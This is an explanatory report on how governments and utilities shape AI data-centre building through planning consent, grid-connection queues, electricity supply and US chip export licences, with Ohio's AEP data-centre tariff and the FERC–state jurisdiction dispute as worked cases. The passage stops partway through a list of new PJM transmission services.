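# Permits for AI data centres: how states allocate electricity, land, grid connections and chip exports

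## What an AI data centre needs, and who must approve it

An AI data centre is a building or group of buildings filled with the specialised chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The chips' computing capacity is called compute. Engineers measure it by counting the chips or by adding up the electrical power they draw, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW); one gigawatt is 1,000 MW, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A developer needs four inputs: land with consent to build on it, a grid connection, electricity, and the chips themselves. For each input, a public authority or a company bound by public rules can usually refuse approval, delay it or attach conditions. Depending on how each approval works in practice, governments may therefore be able to influence how much compute exists, where it is located, who owns it and on what terms, and regions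 with spare power may get a lasting head start.

Gigawatt campuses already exist, including one in Abilene, Texas, where OpenAI uses chips that Oracle owns. Epoch AI, a research group, tracks such sites through satellite images and permit files, and its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026. The computing equipment in each building has about 103 MW of power. Cooling and electrical losses bring the total to roughly 147 MW per building, by the estimate in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, or nearly 1.2 GW for the campus. Epoch estimates that a data centre typically costs $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, about two-thirds of it for computing hardware.

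### From site search to first training run

Suppose a developer wants a campus that draws 1 GW in total. It begins with land, ideally a large plot close to a high-voltage line. The sale is a private bargain, but the local government decides whether a data centre may stand there, through zoning or planning rules and often an environmental review. Building, water and air-quality permits follow. (Most sites need the air-quality permit even if they take all their power from the grid, because their backup diesel generators pollute when they run.)

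The time it takes to get planning consent varies too much with the place and who objects for a typical figure to be useful. In one fast case, Crusoe, the developer at Abilene, won approval for a 360 MW gas plant six days after filing, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Giga Energy, which builds energy infrastructure and so has a service to sell, estimates 12 to 24 months for construction and three to six months for testing. It expects a whole project to take at least two years, and three or more for very large sites and in markets with tight permitting.

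Meanwhile the developer applies for a grid connection. The network operator studies whether its lines and substations can carry the new demand. If they can't, the network needs upgrades, which the developer generally pays for in the United States. American regional operators require this separate study for customers above a threshold of between 10 and 75 MW, according to Compute Law Blog's *Large load grid connection and study agreements for AI data centers*, so a 1 GW campus would need one in any of their regions.

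The grid connection is usually the longest wait. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor, citing the property consultancy JLL, gives a US average of four years from the first request to delivery of the contracted power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The shell of the building takes 18 to 24 months. Waits are longer in the crowded European hubs. JLL figures reproduced by Archdesk, a construction software firm, put them at about eight years in London and ten in Amsterdam. The order in which grid operators serve applicants varies widely between countries.

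The developer also has to contract with a utility or generator for electricity, or build a power plant on the site. Cleanview reports lead times of up to seven years for combined-cycle gas turbines, the efficient type used in most large gas plants. Crusoe avoided that wait by buying smaller turbines derived from jet engines. It ordered the first ten in December 2024, and the plant at Abilene looked complete to Epoch in satellite images from March 2026, about 15 months later.

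An American site needs no export licence for its chips, but it must secure an order from Nvidia, which is difficult. SiliconANGLE puts Nvidia's supply at roughly 70% of demand, and the company expects constraints to last at least through its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028. Big orders arrive in instalments. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company announced 2 million additional chips for Amazon's cloud business, to be delivered over about two years.

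Exporting chips to a site abroad may also require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls such exports. The law gives BIS 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president. BIS took an average of 62 days to process applications for goods of all kinds in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* includes industry data showing an average of 76 days for chip exports to allies such as Canada and Japan in the first half of 2025.

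Exporters report longer reviews than those in the official figures. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey drew only 31 substantive responses, and exporters with a grievance were perhaps more likely to answer. But the official figures may understate delays, because an average over decided applications would leave out those still waiting.

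The last stage is fitting out the building and installing the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the chips. Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and the first building was fully running in late September, 16 months after land clearing began. A training run can then start in that building while the rest of the campus is still being built. The eighth building followed about 13 months after the first.

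Sixteen months is compatible with a four-year wait for power because the two periods are measured from different starting points. JLL counts from the connection request, while Epoch counts from the first visible earthworks, when much of the paperwork may already be over. Epoch's list also leaves out projects that never broke ground. Abilene already had a 200 MW substation dating from 2022, which was large enough for the first building while contractors were still working on a 1 GW substation next to it. A developer starting from nothing and facing the average American wait could spend two years on applications before pouring concrete and still finish the buildings before the power arrived.

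Lead time is a poor guide to which approval matters most. Even a slow export licence takes less time than a typical grid connection, and the application can proceed during construction. The licence still puts the project at risk because the government may refuse it.

### What counts as a state-controlled permit

A state-controlled permit is any permission needed to build or run a data centre that a public body, or a company bound by public rules, can grant, attach conditions to, delay or refuse. This definition is based on practical effect; the permissions differ greatly in law, most of all in how much discretion they give the decision-maker.

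An export licence leaves the government the most discretion. It may refuse a licence on grounds of foreign policy or national security, and may change its policy towards a whole country even when nothing about the applicants has changed. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that on 16 November BIS filed a rule adding licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying companies headquartered in the United States. The rule took effect three days later. Wide discretion need not mean frequent refusal. In fiscal 2023, BIS approved 85% of nearly 38,000 applications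 across all goods.

Planning consent normally rests on legal criteria. The authority checks a proposal against a land-use plan and rules on matters such as noise, water and traffic, and an applicant who thinks it misapplied these criteria can usually appeal. Officials have some discretion, and much more where the land must first be rezoned, but they must give reasons the law recognises, and dislike of the foreign policy of the tenant's home country is not ordinarily one of them.

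In many countries, grid connection is a regulated service. The network company has a monopoly, so the law requires it to connect all applicants on equal terms and gives it no general power to refuse. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, for national rules to make large connections "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory". In June 2026 FERC ordered all six regional grid operators to evaluate their own rules for large customers, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

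Some developers instead buy electricity or land from a state-owned company under an ordinary commercial contract. The company can refuse the deal or ask a higher price, and the developer may have nothing to appeal against.

A regulated service or a commercial contract can work like a permit, though neither is one in law, because the developer has no alternative. A right to a connection is of little use without a date. Data centre businesses replace their chips every few years, so an offer of power in eight years is close to a refusal. The regulator can also change the general terms, for example by requiring larger deposits or on-site generation, as long as it treats similar applicants the same way. Control is less formal when the supplier is state-owned. If that company generates most of the country's power, the ministers who appoint its board can favour or block a project without issuing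 a decision that a court could review.

Many obstacles to building a data centre fall outside the definition of a permit. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, lists shortages of skilled labour, shortages of equipment and local opposition as threats even to projects backed by large technology companies. Of these, only local opposition works through a permit. A government that has approved everything still doesn't get its data centre if Nvidia serves another customer first or a turbine maker has sold out.

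### A connection is not electricity

A grid connection is the right to draw up to a stated amount of power at one point of the network. It says nothing about who will generate that power. A 1 GW campus running flat out for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, and some power station has to produce it hour by hour. The power a campus can use is therefore:

usable power = on-site generation + the smaller of (connection capacity, electricity available through it)

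With a 1 GW connection, 600 MW of available supply and no plant of its own, a campus runs at 600 MW.

Compute Law Blog quotes an industry estimate that utilities in PJM, the grid region covering 13 Mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, have promised to serve about twice as much new large demand as the region's planned new generation can support. Often a network operator grants the grid connection while other authorities license the power station. Some regulators deliberately link the two decisions. Archdesk reports that a data centre seeking a new connection in Dublin must have on-site generation or batteries that can meet its full demand.

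Grid connections can be firm or non-firm. Firm service provides power at all times except in emergencies. With non-firm service, the operator may order the customer to use less power whenever the grid is short, which is called curtailment. Non-firm service is quicker to grant because the operator does not have to build for the hour of the year when the grid is most strained. Under the Department of Energy's proposal, studies for customers who accept curtailment would take about 60 days. FERC told PJM to offer certain data centres built beside power plants an interim non-firm service while upgrades are under way. In Compute Law Blog's judgement, starting early often matters more to AI developers than avoiding a small risk of occasional cuts. Even with firm service, Texas requires new sites of 75 MW or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in the most severe emergencies.

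### How many chips a gigawatt can run

Nvidia's NVL72 racks each hold 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The manufacturer HPE rates its version of the GB300 rack, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, at 132 to 140 kilowatts (kW), or 1.8 to 1.9 kW per GPU, including the rack's ordinary processors and memory. Networking between racks, storage and management machines add about 14%, by Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*, a reference design for the slightly older GB200, gives a similar total of 1.2 megawatts (MW) for eight racks, or 2.08 kW per GPU. The two totals are not fully independent, because Epoch took its 14% from that design. Abilene provides a better check. Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building, divided by the roughly 50,000 GPUs that Epoch estimates for the first one, gives 2.06 kW per GPU.

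Cooling and electrical losses add to the power a data centre needs. To account for them, Epoch multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and by 1.4 for other operators. With the 1.2 multiplier, each GPU needs 2.5 kW of facility power, so a gigawatt can run 400,000 GPUs.

| Hardware and what the gigawatt covers | Power per GPU | GPUs per GW |
|---|---|---|
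| Blackwell, IT power only | 2.08 kW | 480,000 |
| Blackwell, whole facility, large cloud company | 2.5 kW | 400,000 |
| Blackwell, whole facility, other operators | 2.9 kW | 340,000 |
| Vera Rubin, Supermicro's design | 4.3 kW | 230,000 |

A popular rule of thumb is that one gigawatt can power 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs. TweakTown's *OpenAI and NVIDIA's new AI project requires 4-5 million GPUs* quotes a matching remark from September 2025 by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that 10 GW meant roughly 4 to 5 million GPUs. The rule holds for Blackwell GPUs, but the upper end is right only if the gigawatt excludes power for cooling.

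It doesn't hold for the newest racks. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allots 5 MW to every 1,152 GPUs of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. These GPUs are already on sale. In November, Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion quarterly revenue. A gigawatt powers fewer Rubin chips than earlier ones, but they do more work, up to ten times as much per watt according to Supermicro. That is a seller's best case, but it is fairly clear that work per watt is rising, so a chip count means little unless it names the generation.

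### The smaller of two limits

Outside the United States, where a site depends on licensed chips, two ceilings apply at once:

compute built = the smaller of (usable power ÷ power per chip, chips the licences allow)

If a country has a finished 1 GW campus and licences for 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, the chips draw 250 MW at 2.5 kW each, leaving 750 MW unused. Approving a second gigawatt would make room for 800,000 GPUs in total but add no compute. Licences for another 100,000 GPUs would double the country's compute without any new power lines. If the original licences had covered 600,000 GPUs, power would be the limit instead. The first gigawatt would run 400,000 of them, and the remaining 200,000 would need another 500 MW.

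The rule leaves out two things. First, a licence allows a purchase but doesn't guarantee delivery, so while Nvidia is short of supply, the second limit may be lower than the licensed number of chips. Inside the United States, where no export licence applies, only deliveries set that limit. Second, a country can add chips that fall outside American control, if it can find any good enough to be worth the electricity.

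## How scarce grid capacity is shared out

A developer may have land, money and chips on order and still find that the local network has no spare capacity. According to *From Grid to Chip* (2026), network operators usually calculate spare capacity by taking the most power their lines and substations can carry without overheating and subtracting what they have already promised to others. An operator that offers non-firm service, which it can interrupt, as well as firm service will find more spare capacity than one that offers only firm service. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), an essay in the magazine Works in Progress, cites an estimate that an area covering most of the United States could take 76 GW of new demand if the new customers disconnected for 22 hours a year.

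Applicants in popular regions request more grid capacity than the operator has, however it measures that capacity. The operator needs a rule for choosing between them, and the rule affects which companies can build and how much say a government has in the choice.

### First come, first served

Traditionally, the operator processes applications in the order they arrive. It checks each one against the capacity left over by earlier applicants, and whoever gets approval first has the first claim. *Managing the electricity distribution connection queue in Great Britain* (Pollitt, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) notes that no regulation obliges British network companies to work this way. Their licences only forbid unfair discrimination between applicants, and going by application date is an easy way to show that they have not discriminated. American regulators adopted the rule in the early 2000s,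 according to Works in Progress, because they worried that utilities would favour their own power plants over those of new competitors. The networks had plenty of spare capacity then, so being further back in the queue made little difference to an applicant.

The rule favours early filing, which has little to do with how useful a project is. *Works in Progress* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares the result to a congested airport where "small Cessnas can bump 747s". *The End of the Grid's Gold Rush Era*, which is about power plants, makes a similar complaint that arbitrary filing dates determine how a scarce network is used.

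Withdrawals make things worse because the operator may have to redo the studies for projects further back in the queue. Each study assumes that the projects ahead will go forward and that the network upgrades they need will exist. In a passage mainly about power plants, Works in Progress reports that applicants withdrew 72% of the connection requests they had made since 2000. It also describes a 242 MW wind farm whose bill for network upgrades rose from $33.5 million to $99 million after a restudy, when the turbines were already running.

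### Why one project becomes five applications

Most of those withdrawals can be explained without assuming bad faith. Pollitt and colleagues point out that a place in the queue is an option, meaning that the holder may connect but doesn't have to. The price is regulated and low, so an applicant loses little by asking for more power than it needs, and earlier than it needs it. The economists Harvill and Ankum, also writing about power plants, conclude that speculative requests are a rational response to a mispriced good. For data centres, Forward Market Design's *Price-first interconnection for large loads* reports that developers often apply in several places to find the best location for a single project.

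Suppose a developer needs one 100 MW data centre and has found five suitable sites, each served by a different utility. At each site it has a 30% chance of an early connection, independent of the others. An early connection is worth an extra $50 million to the developer, a modest sum next to the roughly $3 billion that 100 MW of data centre costs at Epoch AI's estimate. Each application costs $100,000, which is the fee that the utility AEP Ohio charges to study a project of this size. (The 30% and the $50 million are invented.)

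| Applications filed | Chance of at least one early connection | Expected gain from the last application |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $15.0 million |
| 2 | 51% | $10.5 million |
| 3 | 66% | $7.4 million |
| 4 | 76% | $5.1 million |
| 5 | 83% | $3.6 million |

The fifth application adds $3.6 million in expected value for $100,000, so the developer files at all five sites. With more sites to choose from, it would keep filing until the fifteenth. If ten developers behave like this, the utilities receive 50 applications for 5,000 MW, and at least 40 of them will not lead to a data centre. The extra studies make everyone wait longer, and developers file more speculative requests as waits become longer and less predictable.

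If the developer must also pay a deposit of $80,000 per MW, or $8 million per site, it loses that money wherever it doesn't build. A second application is still worthwhile, because it adds $10.5 million and costs $8.1 million. A third would add only $7.4 million, so the developer stops at two. With a deposit of $120,000 per MW, it applies at only one site.

The deposit deters extra applications only if the developer loses it by withdrawing. If the developer could get its $8 million back, each extra application would cost it only the fee and a year's interest at 8%, about $740,000 in total, and it would file at all five sites again.

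A forfeitable deposit also deters a speculator who never intends to build. If an early place sells for $10 million, a 30% chance of one is worth $3 million, far more than a $100,000 fee. With the $8 million deposit, the speculator would lose that sum 70% of the time, for an average net loss of $2.6 million. However, the deposit also stops a developer who has a real customer but can't raise $8 million.

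### Other rules for choosing

Many operators now apply readiness tests, which favour projects that are further along by requiring developers to show land rights, planning consent or finance to join the queue or keep their place. *A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends higher entry thresholds for American queues and reports that in Texas many of the projects planned for after 2026 had not yet submitted the required studies. How well a test filters projects depends on how much the proof costs. An option to buy land is fairly cheap, and AEP Ohio accepts one as control of the site. Full planning consent is a better sign of intent, but developers have to pay for it before they know when the power will come, which favours companies that can afford to lose the money.

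Deposits put the applicant's money at risk. A minimum bill does the same after connection by making the customer pay for a set share of its reserved capacity, even if that capacity goes unused. This discourages a developer from reserving 300 MW for a 100 MW project. Both tools favour developers with confidence in their project and those with access to cash, and the operator can't easily tell which of the two lies behind an application.

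An operator can also study applications in batches. It collects the requests that arrive within a set period and models them together, so one withdrawal upsets the results less, and applicants share the cost of a large upgrade that might have been too expensive for any one of them. Works in Progress considers this a necessary reform but says the backlog has kept growing. A batch study shows what serving every applicant would require. If there isn't enough capacity for the whole batch, the operator still needs another rule to decide who goes first.

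One such rule is a ranking by public criteria, which auction theorists call a beauty contest. Pollitt and colleagues suggest that the criteria could include financial strength, a record of connecting on time, local jobs created and value added to the national economy. A ranking favours the projects the authority wants if the authority can measure the qualities it is looking for. Applicants have an incentive to exaggerate the number of jobs they will create when nobody will check later. They also know things the authority doesn't, such as whether neighbours are about to object.

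In an auction or price-based tender, capacity goes to the highest bidders. This selects for applicants who expect the highest private return and have the means to pay.

Finally, an authority can reserve capacity before anyone applies, for a named project, a class of customers or a zone. The chosen developers get certainty early, and the authority can steer them towards places where the network has room. But if a chosen project is delayed, its reserved capacity sits idle while others wait. Companies also have good reason to lobby for reservations.

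### Evidence from 17 markets

The broadest comparison so far is *Powering the Data Center Boom*, which the research firm BloombergNEF published on 11 November 2026. The review, commissioned by Bloomberg Philanthropies, covers seven types of grid-connection policy in 17 markets: minimum maturity requirements (the readiness tests above), competitive processes, financial commitments, cluster studies (batches), bring-your-own-generation rules, flexibility requirements and special economic zones. Two of these reduce the shortage instead of determining who bears it. Bring-your-own-generation rules require developers to add new power supply to offset their demand, and flexibility requirements make them accept non-firm connections.

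BloombergNEF judged each type of policy on whether it is simple to design and run, how much it burdens developers, whether there is strong evidence that it speeds up connections, and whether it gives data centres a cleaner energy supply.

Most of the policies are too new to judge their effect on connection times or emissions. Maturity requirements do well on simplicity and burden, but BloombergNEF found minimal evidence that strict ones speed up connections, and none yet that the Texas batch study has helped. It found stronger evidence for financial commitments, citing AEP Ohio, whose pipeline of proposed projects fell from more than 30 GW to 13 GW under a special tariff for data centres. However, a shorter list doesn't necessarily mean faster connections, and those two figures oversimplify the Ohio case.

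### Ohio's data centre tariff

Data centre demand in central Ohio grew from 100 MW in 2020 to about 600 MW in 2024, and AEP Ohio expected 5 GW by 2030, according to the trade magazine POWER. The utility also had inquiries and preliminary requests from more than 50 customers at more than 90 sites, totalling more than 30 GW, while the peak demand of all its existing customers has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centres in the region in 2023 because it had run out of capacity to bring in more power, and it listed them in the order they had contacted it.

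In May 2024 the utility asked the state regulator, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO), for a separate data centre tariff. Its first proposal would have made data centres pay for 90 to 95% of their projected demand for ten years (RTO Insider, *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs*). Two coalitions then filed rival settlements. Microsoft, Google, Amazon's data centre company and a manufacturers' group signed one. AEP Ohio, the regulator's staff, the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which is the state's consumer advocate, and Walmart signed the other. The consumer advocate's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the technology companies' version would have shifted more costs onto household bills. In an order announced on 9 July, PUCO (2025) adopted the utility's version and told the utility to lift the moratorium as soon as possible.

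AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* sets the terms for new data centres of 25 MW or more. A developer must control its site and pay a study fee of $10,000 to $100,000. It then signs a contract that covers a build-up period of up to four years and the eight years after that. Throughout the contract it pays for most of its contracted capacity even if the machines are off, so a 100 MW data centre pays for at least 82.5 MW. It must also post collateral worth half the minimum charges over the full contract. It can leave early only once five years have passed since the build-up period, and must then pay three more years of minimum charges. pv magazine USA's *Utilities can manage data center demand with focused tariffs and rate design* (2025) reports an estimate that the tariff may add nearly $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100 MW facility.

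Applicants dropped out in two steps:

| Stage | What applicants had to do | Proposed demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tariff | Contact the utility | Over 30,000 MW, over 90 sites |
| By 8 September 2025 | Control a site and pay the study fee | 13,023 MW, 36 sites |
| By February 2026 | Sign the contract and accept the collateral rules | 5,642 MW |

BloombergNEF's figure of 13 GW is for the middle stage. By the last stage, the original total had fallen by more than 80%. In E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, an AEP Ohio director says the rules are meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers".

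The missing projects may have been speculative, or they may have belonged to poorer companies. The fee can't have excluded many serious developers at the first step, since anyone able to build a $3 billion data centre can find $100,000. Some may have left because they already knew what collateral the contract would require. But much of the 30 GW was probably never firmly planned, since the utility itself described it as inquiries and preliminary requests. The Highland County Press' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff working, critics aren't buying it* reports that the Ohio Manufacturers' Association, a trade group, believes the utility's figures were inflated from the beginning. If so, part of the fall was a correction of the starting number, and the tariff deserves less credit for it.

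The average proposed site hardly changed in size, from about 330 MW to about 360 MW, so small projects don't seem to have dropped out much more often than large ones. (A small company can propose a large site, of course.)

Wealth may have played a bigger part at the second step, when another 7.4 GW dropped out. Customers don't have to post collateral if they have a credit rating of at least A- from S&P and A3 from Moody's, and cash worth more than ten times the collateral. Everyone else has to provide a guarantee worth half of their total minimum bills for up to 12 years. A small developer can avoid this if a rich sponsor co-signs the contract, but without one it has to tie up money that its largest competitors don't have to.

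The long wait for power was another reason to leave. In a letter to applicants that November, AEP Ohio (2025) said it couldn't serve any of the 13 GW until a new high-voltage line was finished, in about late 2031. Some 4.4 GW would also need a second regional upgrade, for which the planning estimate was 2033. A well-funded developer with a real customer could reasonably have left and built in another state. The totals don't show who left or why, so it would be wrong to count all 7.4 GW as speculation.

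The utility has less reason than the applicants to care whether a developer is speculating or merely short of money. The tariff exists to stop other customers from paying for lines that nobody uses, and a sincere developer who goes bankrupt leaves the same unpaid bill as a speculator who walks away. But whether the rule removes idle claims or small rivals matters a good deal for competition between AI companies. The largest companies fought this tariff even though the collateral exemption favours them, presumably because long contracts and minimum bills are expensive for them too.

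The tariff may have brought some connections forward. The utility had assigned the first 5,454.5 MW in the central Ohio queue to the 2031 group, and said it would move later projects up if earlier ones didn't sign. Developers signed for 4,842 MW there, less than the 2031 group's original total. Reports differ on the resulting dates. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks* gives service dates by 2030, while the broadcaster WOWO reports that the utility expects all its contracted data centres, old and new, to come online by 2035.

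The older contracts total 12,219 MW, more than twice what developers signed under the tariff. Those customers are exempt from its terms for now, although AEP Ohio says a pending rate case could change that. They got capacity sooner and on easier conditions because they signed first.

Manufacturers still dispute the utility's numbers and are challenging the tariff before the Ohio Supreme Court. According to Utility Dive, they say AEP Ohio inflated the forecast it sent to the regional grid operator by at least 3.3 GW, because it assumed data centres would draw 85% of the power they had requested, up from 60% before the tariff. The utility replied that it was switching to a forecast based only on signed contracts. A utility may welcome high forecasts, since American regulators generally let it earn a return on what it builds. *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*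 (Martucci, 2026) lists this profit model among the things complicating such efforts. In August 2026 PUCO ordered further steps, this time to protect AEP Ohio's other customers from the effect of data centres on energy prices.

### Auction or ranking

Under Ohio's tariff, applicants had to show whether they could afford a commitment, but AEP Ohio kept them in the original queue order regardless of how much each valued an early connection. Many economists would rather auction the early places, because a developer's bid reflects what it privately knows about its chances of getting permits, finding customers and building on time. A developer that files at five sites to use one would also have to pay for all five. Harvill and Ankum cite the American spectrum auctions that began in the 1990s, when the government started selling radio frequencies to mobile phone companies and others instead of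 assigning them administratively.

The simplest proposal, from Works in Progress, is for grid operators to keep their regular annual batch but also run small fast-track batches through the year, open to the highest bidders. Several American grid operators already have fast tracks for power plants, but they choose entrants by administrative criteria.

Li, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Risk-Aware Allocation of Transmission Capacity for AI Data Centers*, present a fuller design, funded by an Amazon research award. They divide capacity into lots defined by size, location and risk of interruption, so firm and non-firm capacity at the same substation are separate lots. Developers bid in rounds and can bid on any number of lots at once. After each round, the auctioneer posts the highest bid on each lot, and a new bid must exceed it by a minimum amount.

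Under certain conditions, this process reaches a competitive equilibrium, in which every developer holds the set of lots it likes best at the final prices and any unsold lot has a price of zero. The main condition is that lots are substitutes, meaning that when the price of one rises, a bidder still wants the others it was bidding for. This holds for a developer who would take any one of five sites, but not for one who needs 1 GW in one place if the operator sells it as two lots of 500 MW. If one lot becomes too expensive, the other may be worthless to that developer, who might already be the highest bidder for it. The proof also assumes that developers bid in each round for what they want at the current prices, which a large company hoping to keep prices down may not do.

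Even when bidders are honest, selling capacity to the highest bidder per MW can leave some unused and bring in less money if projects differ in size. A substation might have 100 MW free, with one developer offering $100,000 per MW for 70 MW and two others offering $90,000 per MW for 50 MW each. Accepting the highest price first would bring in $7 million and leave 30 MW unused, too little for either of the others. Accepting the two smaller projects would bring in $9 million and use all the capacity. Pollitt and colleagues compare this to packing a knapsack, and the best combination is hard to find when there are many bids.

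Forward Market Design, which offers to help grid operators with such schemes, proposes that the operator publish a connection price for every point on the network instead of taking bids. Developers who committed and paid up front would have an agreement in about six months. They would know the price in advance, but the operator would have to guess what to charge, and if it guessed too low, a queue would form again.

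Another approach keeps the queue but lets applicants trade positions. Pollitt and colleagues propose a trial on Britain's local networks, where an applicant could move up only by swapping with someone whose connection is at least as large, so that the swap doesn't delay anyone else. They also warn that trading attracts scalpers, who would join the queue only to sell their place. In Ohio, a customer may transfer up to a quarter of its contracted capacity, but both sides must attest that neither paid the other anything beyond the costs of the transfer. This rule removes the profit from scalping, but it also removes most of the incentive for a slow project to give up capacity to a faster one.

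A common objection to all these schemes is that ability to pay is a poor measure of public value. A bid reflects what a connection is worth to the bidder, so an AI company could outbid a hospital or a housing estate whose connection would benefit the public more. Li and colleagues avoid that comparison by limiting their auction to data centres, but somebody must still make the political decision of how much capacity data centres get.

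Critics also expect incumbents to outbid entrants. The largest technology companies have the most cash, and may bid more than the power is worth to them in order to keep rivals from connecting. Harvill and Ankum respond with three rules that they say electricity markets already use: developers who miss milestones lose their place without compensation, no company may hold more than a set share of a region's capacity, and small projects get a separate allocation. The first two would limit hoarding. The third is less useful for AI, because a new company needs a large site to train a leading model. The existing system also favours rich companies, as Ohio's collateral exemption shows, but an auction would at least make them pay for the advantage.

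The comparison with spectrum is limited because grid capacity grows in large steps. Everyone waiting for the same new line gets connected at nearly the same time when it opens, so a better place in the queue matters only if it gets a project connected before that step. In its letter, AEP Ohio said much the same about its own queue, where a project's position mainly determined whether it was in the 2031 group or the 2033 group. An auction there would have sold about two years of earlier service, which is still worth a lot because chips become outdated so quickly.

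Authorities have so far made little use of price. Of the competitive processes that BloombergNEF reviewed, only a tender for sites in France by EDF, the French state-owned power company, considers price. Singapore judges applicants by national strategic objectives, Spain by sustainability, and German grid operators mostly by maturity and technical readiness. Pollitt and colleagues suspect that regulators find financial solutions too difficult, or would rather not admit that market forces might help. Governments may also prefer to rank applicants because a ranking can reward clean power, local jobs or a particular kind of user, whereas a pure auction raises only money. An authority that wants both can set conditions for taking part and let price decide among the applicants who meet them.

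## Grid connections in the United States

American law divides authority over a large grid connection among the local utility, the state utility commission, the regional grid operator and FERC, the federal energy regulator. AEP Ohio's data centre tariff needed only the state commission's approval because it applies to retail customers, even though the applicants are waiting for high-voltage lines in the 13-state network run by PJM, the regional operator. Since October 2025 the federal government has tried to speed up connections and settle who pays for them, with mixed results.

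### Who decides

A developer normally applies first to the local utility, which in most places is a private monopoly. The utility studies the request and builds the connection. The state utility commission approves the terms on which the utility sells power. The regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network across a wider area and plans its expansion, but the lines are owned by other companies, often affiliates of the utilities. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) reviews the operator's tariff, which sets the prices and conditions for using the network.

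A data centre can complete this process without becoming a customer of the regional operator. In PJM, according to FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), the transmission customer is usually a utility acting on the data centre's behalf. A utility that already uses the network notifies PJM of the new demand and amends its service agreement. Some states let large users buy transmission directly, in which case the data centre is the customer.

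| Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| What the wires can carry and which upgrades they need | The utility or other owner of the lines, with the regional operator |
| Price and terms of the electricity the data centre buys | State utility commission |
| Which companies may sell electricity to it | State |
| Whether it may stand on the chosen site | State and local authorities |
| Rules for transmission studies and transmission charges | FERC, normally on a proposal from the operator or line owners |

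Six regional grid operators are under FERC's jurisdiction, and together with their members they serve nearly two-thirds of American electricity demand (Wilson and Li, 2026, *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*). California's operator leaves large connections to the companies that own the lines, and each company has its own rules for studying requests. Much of the Southeast and the West has no regional operator, so utilities there run the transmission network themselves. Most of Texas has a separate grid where FERC does not control wholesale sales, so a pause on approvals there is up to the state.

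### The disputed boundary

The Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over transmission and wholesale sales in interstate commerce. It leaves retail sales, power stations and local distribution lines to the states. Data centres, like factories and refineries, have traditionally counted as retail customers, so states have overseen their connections. By contrast, FERC has set national rules for connecting power stations since 2003.

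The Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, believes FERC should treat large customers much the same way. Like a power plant, a 1 GW campus changes the flows on the interstate network and may force the operator to expand it, which affects the transmission rates that FERC regulates. Wright says federal rules for the connection would leave retail sales and siting to the states. But the connection and the retail sale are hard to separate, because a state that decides which company may supply a data centre, and on what terms, largely decides whether the data centre connects.

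FERC has accepted part of Wright's argument. In June 2026 it claimed exclusive authority over how operators and line owners study a large customer's effect on the transmission network. It reasoned that those studies determine which upgrades the network needs, and that the cost of the upgrades affects federal rates. It relied partly on *New York v. FERC*, a 2002 decision in which the Supreme Court confirmed FERC's authority over transmission that retail customers buy separately from their power. FERC left retail terms, the choice of supplier, siting and construction to the states, and declined for now to rule on the rest of the boundary between federal and state authority.

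### From Wright's proposal to the first new services

Wright had sent his proposal to FERC on 23 October 2025. The law firm White & Case notes that he used section 403 of the Department of Energy Organization Act, which lets an energy secretary propose rules to FERC. FERC is an independent commission and did not have to adopt his proposal.

The proposal covered customers above 20 MW, enough for about 8,000 Blackwell GPUs. The 60-day study would be open to customers who accept curtailment. According to *FERC Order Unlocks New Rules for AI-Driven Demand* by Enchanted Rock, which sells on-site generation, customers could also qualify by agreeing to run their own generators at or near the site. Wright also wanted operators to study a data centre together with any power plant that shares its connection point, since the pair may need fewer upgrades than either would alone.

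FERC already had a case open about data centres built beside power plants in PJM. On 18 December 2025 it found PJM's tariff "unjust and unreasonable", the legal test for replacing one, because the tariff did not make clear what such a data centre had to do or pay. FERC told PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service. Imagine a 500 MW data centre beside a 400 MW gas plant:

- With full network service, the grid must be able to supply all 500 MW if the plant breaks down, and that may require upgrades. A new interim, non-firm version lets the data centre draw power, subject to interruption, while the work goes on.
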